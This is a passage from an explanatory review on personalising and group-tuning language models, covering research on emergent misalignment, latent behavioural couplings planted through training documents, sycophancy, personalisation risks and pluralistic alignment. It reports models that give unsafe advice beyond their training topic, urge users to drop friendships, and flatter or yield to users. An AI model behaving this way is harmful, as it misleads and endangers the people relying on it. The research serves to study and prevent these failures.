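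Community text differs from these datasets because people wrote it and most of it isn't deliberately bad. The OpenAI researchers found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. But Zhang and colleagues found that the most downvoted answers from an online chemistry forum caused broad misalignment, and that the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser extent. The studies used different models and different standards for a bad answer, which may explain the disagreement. A developer who trains a model on a forum should test it on subjects the forum never discusses.

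The amount of spread is partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one topic and measured how often they gave it on others. For each pair of topics, the results fell roughly on a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other topic) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The slope β describes how strongly the behaviour spreads. If α is −1 and β is 0.7, a model that gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions will give them to about 46% of questions about home repairs. If β is 0.4 instead, the figure is about 31%.

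Changing the usual training settings hardly affected the slope, so these settings reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the target behaviour. Training only the last three layers worked better, typically lowering the slope by 0.28 in one Qwen model compared with training every layer. This method might also help a developer who wants a model to adopt a community's style without other changes, but Mukherjee and colleagues tested only unsafe advice and flattery, and it did not reduce the spread of flattery.

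Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Behavioral Couplings* how harmless fine-tuning can bring out an unrelated behaviour. They first trained models on 1,000 documents about an invented character, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. This training had no visible effect. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 answers that only explained science in Ducky's style, and the models began urging users to let their friendships lapse. Across three characters and two models, the unwanted behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to test for it. It never appeared in models that had not been trained on the documents.

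The links could also form a chain. When other documents paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, training on the rubber-duck style made the model recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky. Searching the training data for texts containing both would therefore miss the cause. The researchers could prevent the unwanted behaviour by training the model against it beforehand, but only because they knew what to look for.

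This matters for group-tuned models because ordinary web text is full of such links. If outsiders' writing connects a way of speaking with a stereotype, fine-tuning a model to speak that way could also make it express the stereotype, even if the community's own text never mentions it. This is a guess, since Hahm and colleagues studied only invented characters and their documents made the links unusually strong. Under the instructions for one character, who loved owls and acacia trees, anyone who preferred another animal also had to prefer another tree. Real associations are looser, and the researchers leave open whether the same happens with realistic training data.

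Some of this damage is easy to repair once somebody notices it. In the OpenAI experiments, fine-tuning on about 200 good examples removed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused.

### Harm to the individual user

A model tuned to one person raises different problems. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) revised their 2023 list of the possible effects in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. They list benefits alongside risks because the two are often closely connected.

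| Level | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Finding things faster | Effort of giving feedback |
| Individual | More useful answers | Dependence |
| Individual | Respect for the user's values | Reinforcing the user's biases |
| Individual | Control over the model | Profiling and stereotyping of the user |
| Individual | Empathy and companionship | Treating the model as human |
| Individual | | Loss of privacy |
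| Society | Access for marginalised people | Unequal access |
| Society | Representing more viewpoints | Polarisation |
| Society | Wider participation in development | Malicious use |
| Society | Higher productivity | Loss of jobs |
| Society | | Environmental costs |

The better a model meets someone's needs, the more that person may rely on it, even when it is wrong. A company that earns money from attention has a reason to encourage this reliance, as social media companies have had. Minorities may have to give the most feedback, because the default model suits them least.

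Every method of learning a user's preferences puts privacy at risk, but the other risks depend on the method. A system that infers preferences from what people write is more likely to profile them without their agreement. For a gay user who is not out, a correct guess could be more dangerous than a wrong one. Asking for ratings avoids some of this guessing, but Kirk and colleagues (2023) expect it to reinforce the user's existing tastes more strongly. They also ask how anyone could enforce a legal right to have personal data deleted once a model has learned from it. This is easier when each person has a separate adapter, because a company can delete it, but a model trained on everyone's feedback has no such removable part.

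These papers identify possible harms but do not measure how often they occur. The evidence is stronger for models that confirm their users' views. In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, a model trained to flatter users who asked about law did so about as often when they asked about finance or sport. Developers may also cause flattery by accident. Hahm and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to sound warmer made them more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with the user. A companion tuned to be kind could therefore become less likely to contradict a mistaken user.

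Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control over personalisation, each bound by the rules of the levels above it. The law rules out material such as child abuse content. Companies add their own rules, so one might allow a far-right or far-left persona that another forbids. Users decide the rest, including the style and complexity of answers.

These limits work best when a company runs the model. Someone who downloads an open model and fine-tunes it, as Kilcher did, sets both the company's rules and the user's preferences, so the law is the only outside limit. Legal protection also varies by country. Where same-sex relationships are a crime, the law could prevent a gay user from getting a model that respects his values. Kirk and colleagues mention international rights frameworks as well as national law, but they don't settle which should prevail when the two conflict.

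### A single default also favours somebody

Giving everyone the same model involves these choices too. Kirk and colleagues argue that ordinary preference tuning already personalises a model to the people who supply the judgements, which they call the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Most of the projects they reviewed had fewer than 100 such workers, largely in the United States. In one OpenAI dataset, five contractors supplied half the data. The neutral model in the political experiment also moved opinions, so a default can do this without anyone asking for a slant.

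*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects to averaging itself, because it hides legitimate differences between groups. Customisation lets people depart from the average without first persuading a majority. It could particularly help people whose dialect or disability the default model handles badly.

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways a model could serve people who disagree, such as a hypothetical population in which 70% want to legalise cannabis and 30% do not.

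- **Overton pluralism** means giving all the reasonable answers, so each reply would set out both positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from whichever perspective the user requests, such as that of a libertarian or a Catholic.
- **Distributional pluralism** means matching the population, so the model would support legalisation in about 70% of its replies.

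Most of the group-tuned models in the earlier sections are meant to be steerable or distributional. All three kinds of model, including Overton models, have weaknesses that matter for LGBTQ+ people. An Overton model needs somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, and a loose standard could present hostility to trans people as one side of a balanced debate. A steerable model can flatten a group if the requested perspective is too broad. A distributional model repeats prejudices in proportion to how common they are in the population. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge these problems in general terms and suggest combining distributional pluralism with a limit on what counts as reasonable.

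They also propose tests that record how each member of a "jury" rates an answer, then combine the ratings by an explicit rule. Suppose nine jurors rate one answer at 0.9 and the tenth, the only one it insults, rates it at 0.1. All ten rate another answer at 0.7. The first answer has the higher average, 0.82 to 0.70, but a rule that protects whoever is worst off would favor the second. Ordinary preference tuning involves the same kind of choice but leaves it implicit. Somebody still has to choose the jury, and a jury with no trans members cannot rate an insult to trans people as a trans person would.

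A later survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), accepts the need for pluralism but finds this account incomplete. It distinguishes how a model should handle disagreement from whose judgements define success. A developer who says a model represents queer people would have to specify both, for example by saying that its answers match the distribution of answers among queer adults in one country. The survey treats tuning for one individual as a related but separate problem, because its scheme concerns populations and groups.

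Measuring success is difficult even with a clear target. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies steerable pluralism to organisations that want a model to follow their own decision policies. In one field it studied, models made similarly accurate decisions but differed widely in how closely their reasoning followed the policy. A model could likewise match a community's survey answers for reasons its members would reject, and then fail on a new question.

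*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* argues that better methods are probably not enough. Developers can already design ways to combine feedback that preserve disagreement, but a product with one consistent style of answer is easier to run and sell. The paper predicts that companies will keep averaging feedback unless they explicitly commit to preserving disagreement.

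*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that if a model gives way whenever a user pushes back during a conversation, that user never encounters the disagreement that pluralistic training was supposed to preserve. The paper reports signs of this behavior in two leading models, and calls combining people's preferences "necessary but incomplete". For example, a model could match a country's opinions almost perfectly in a survey and still agree with whichever citizen it is talking to.
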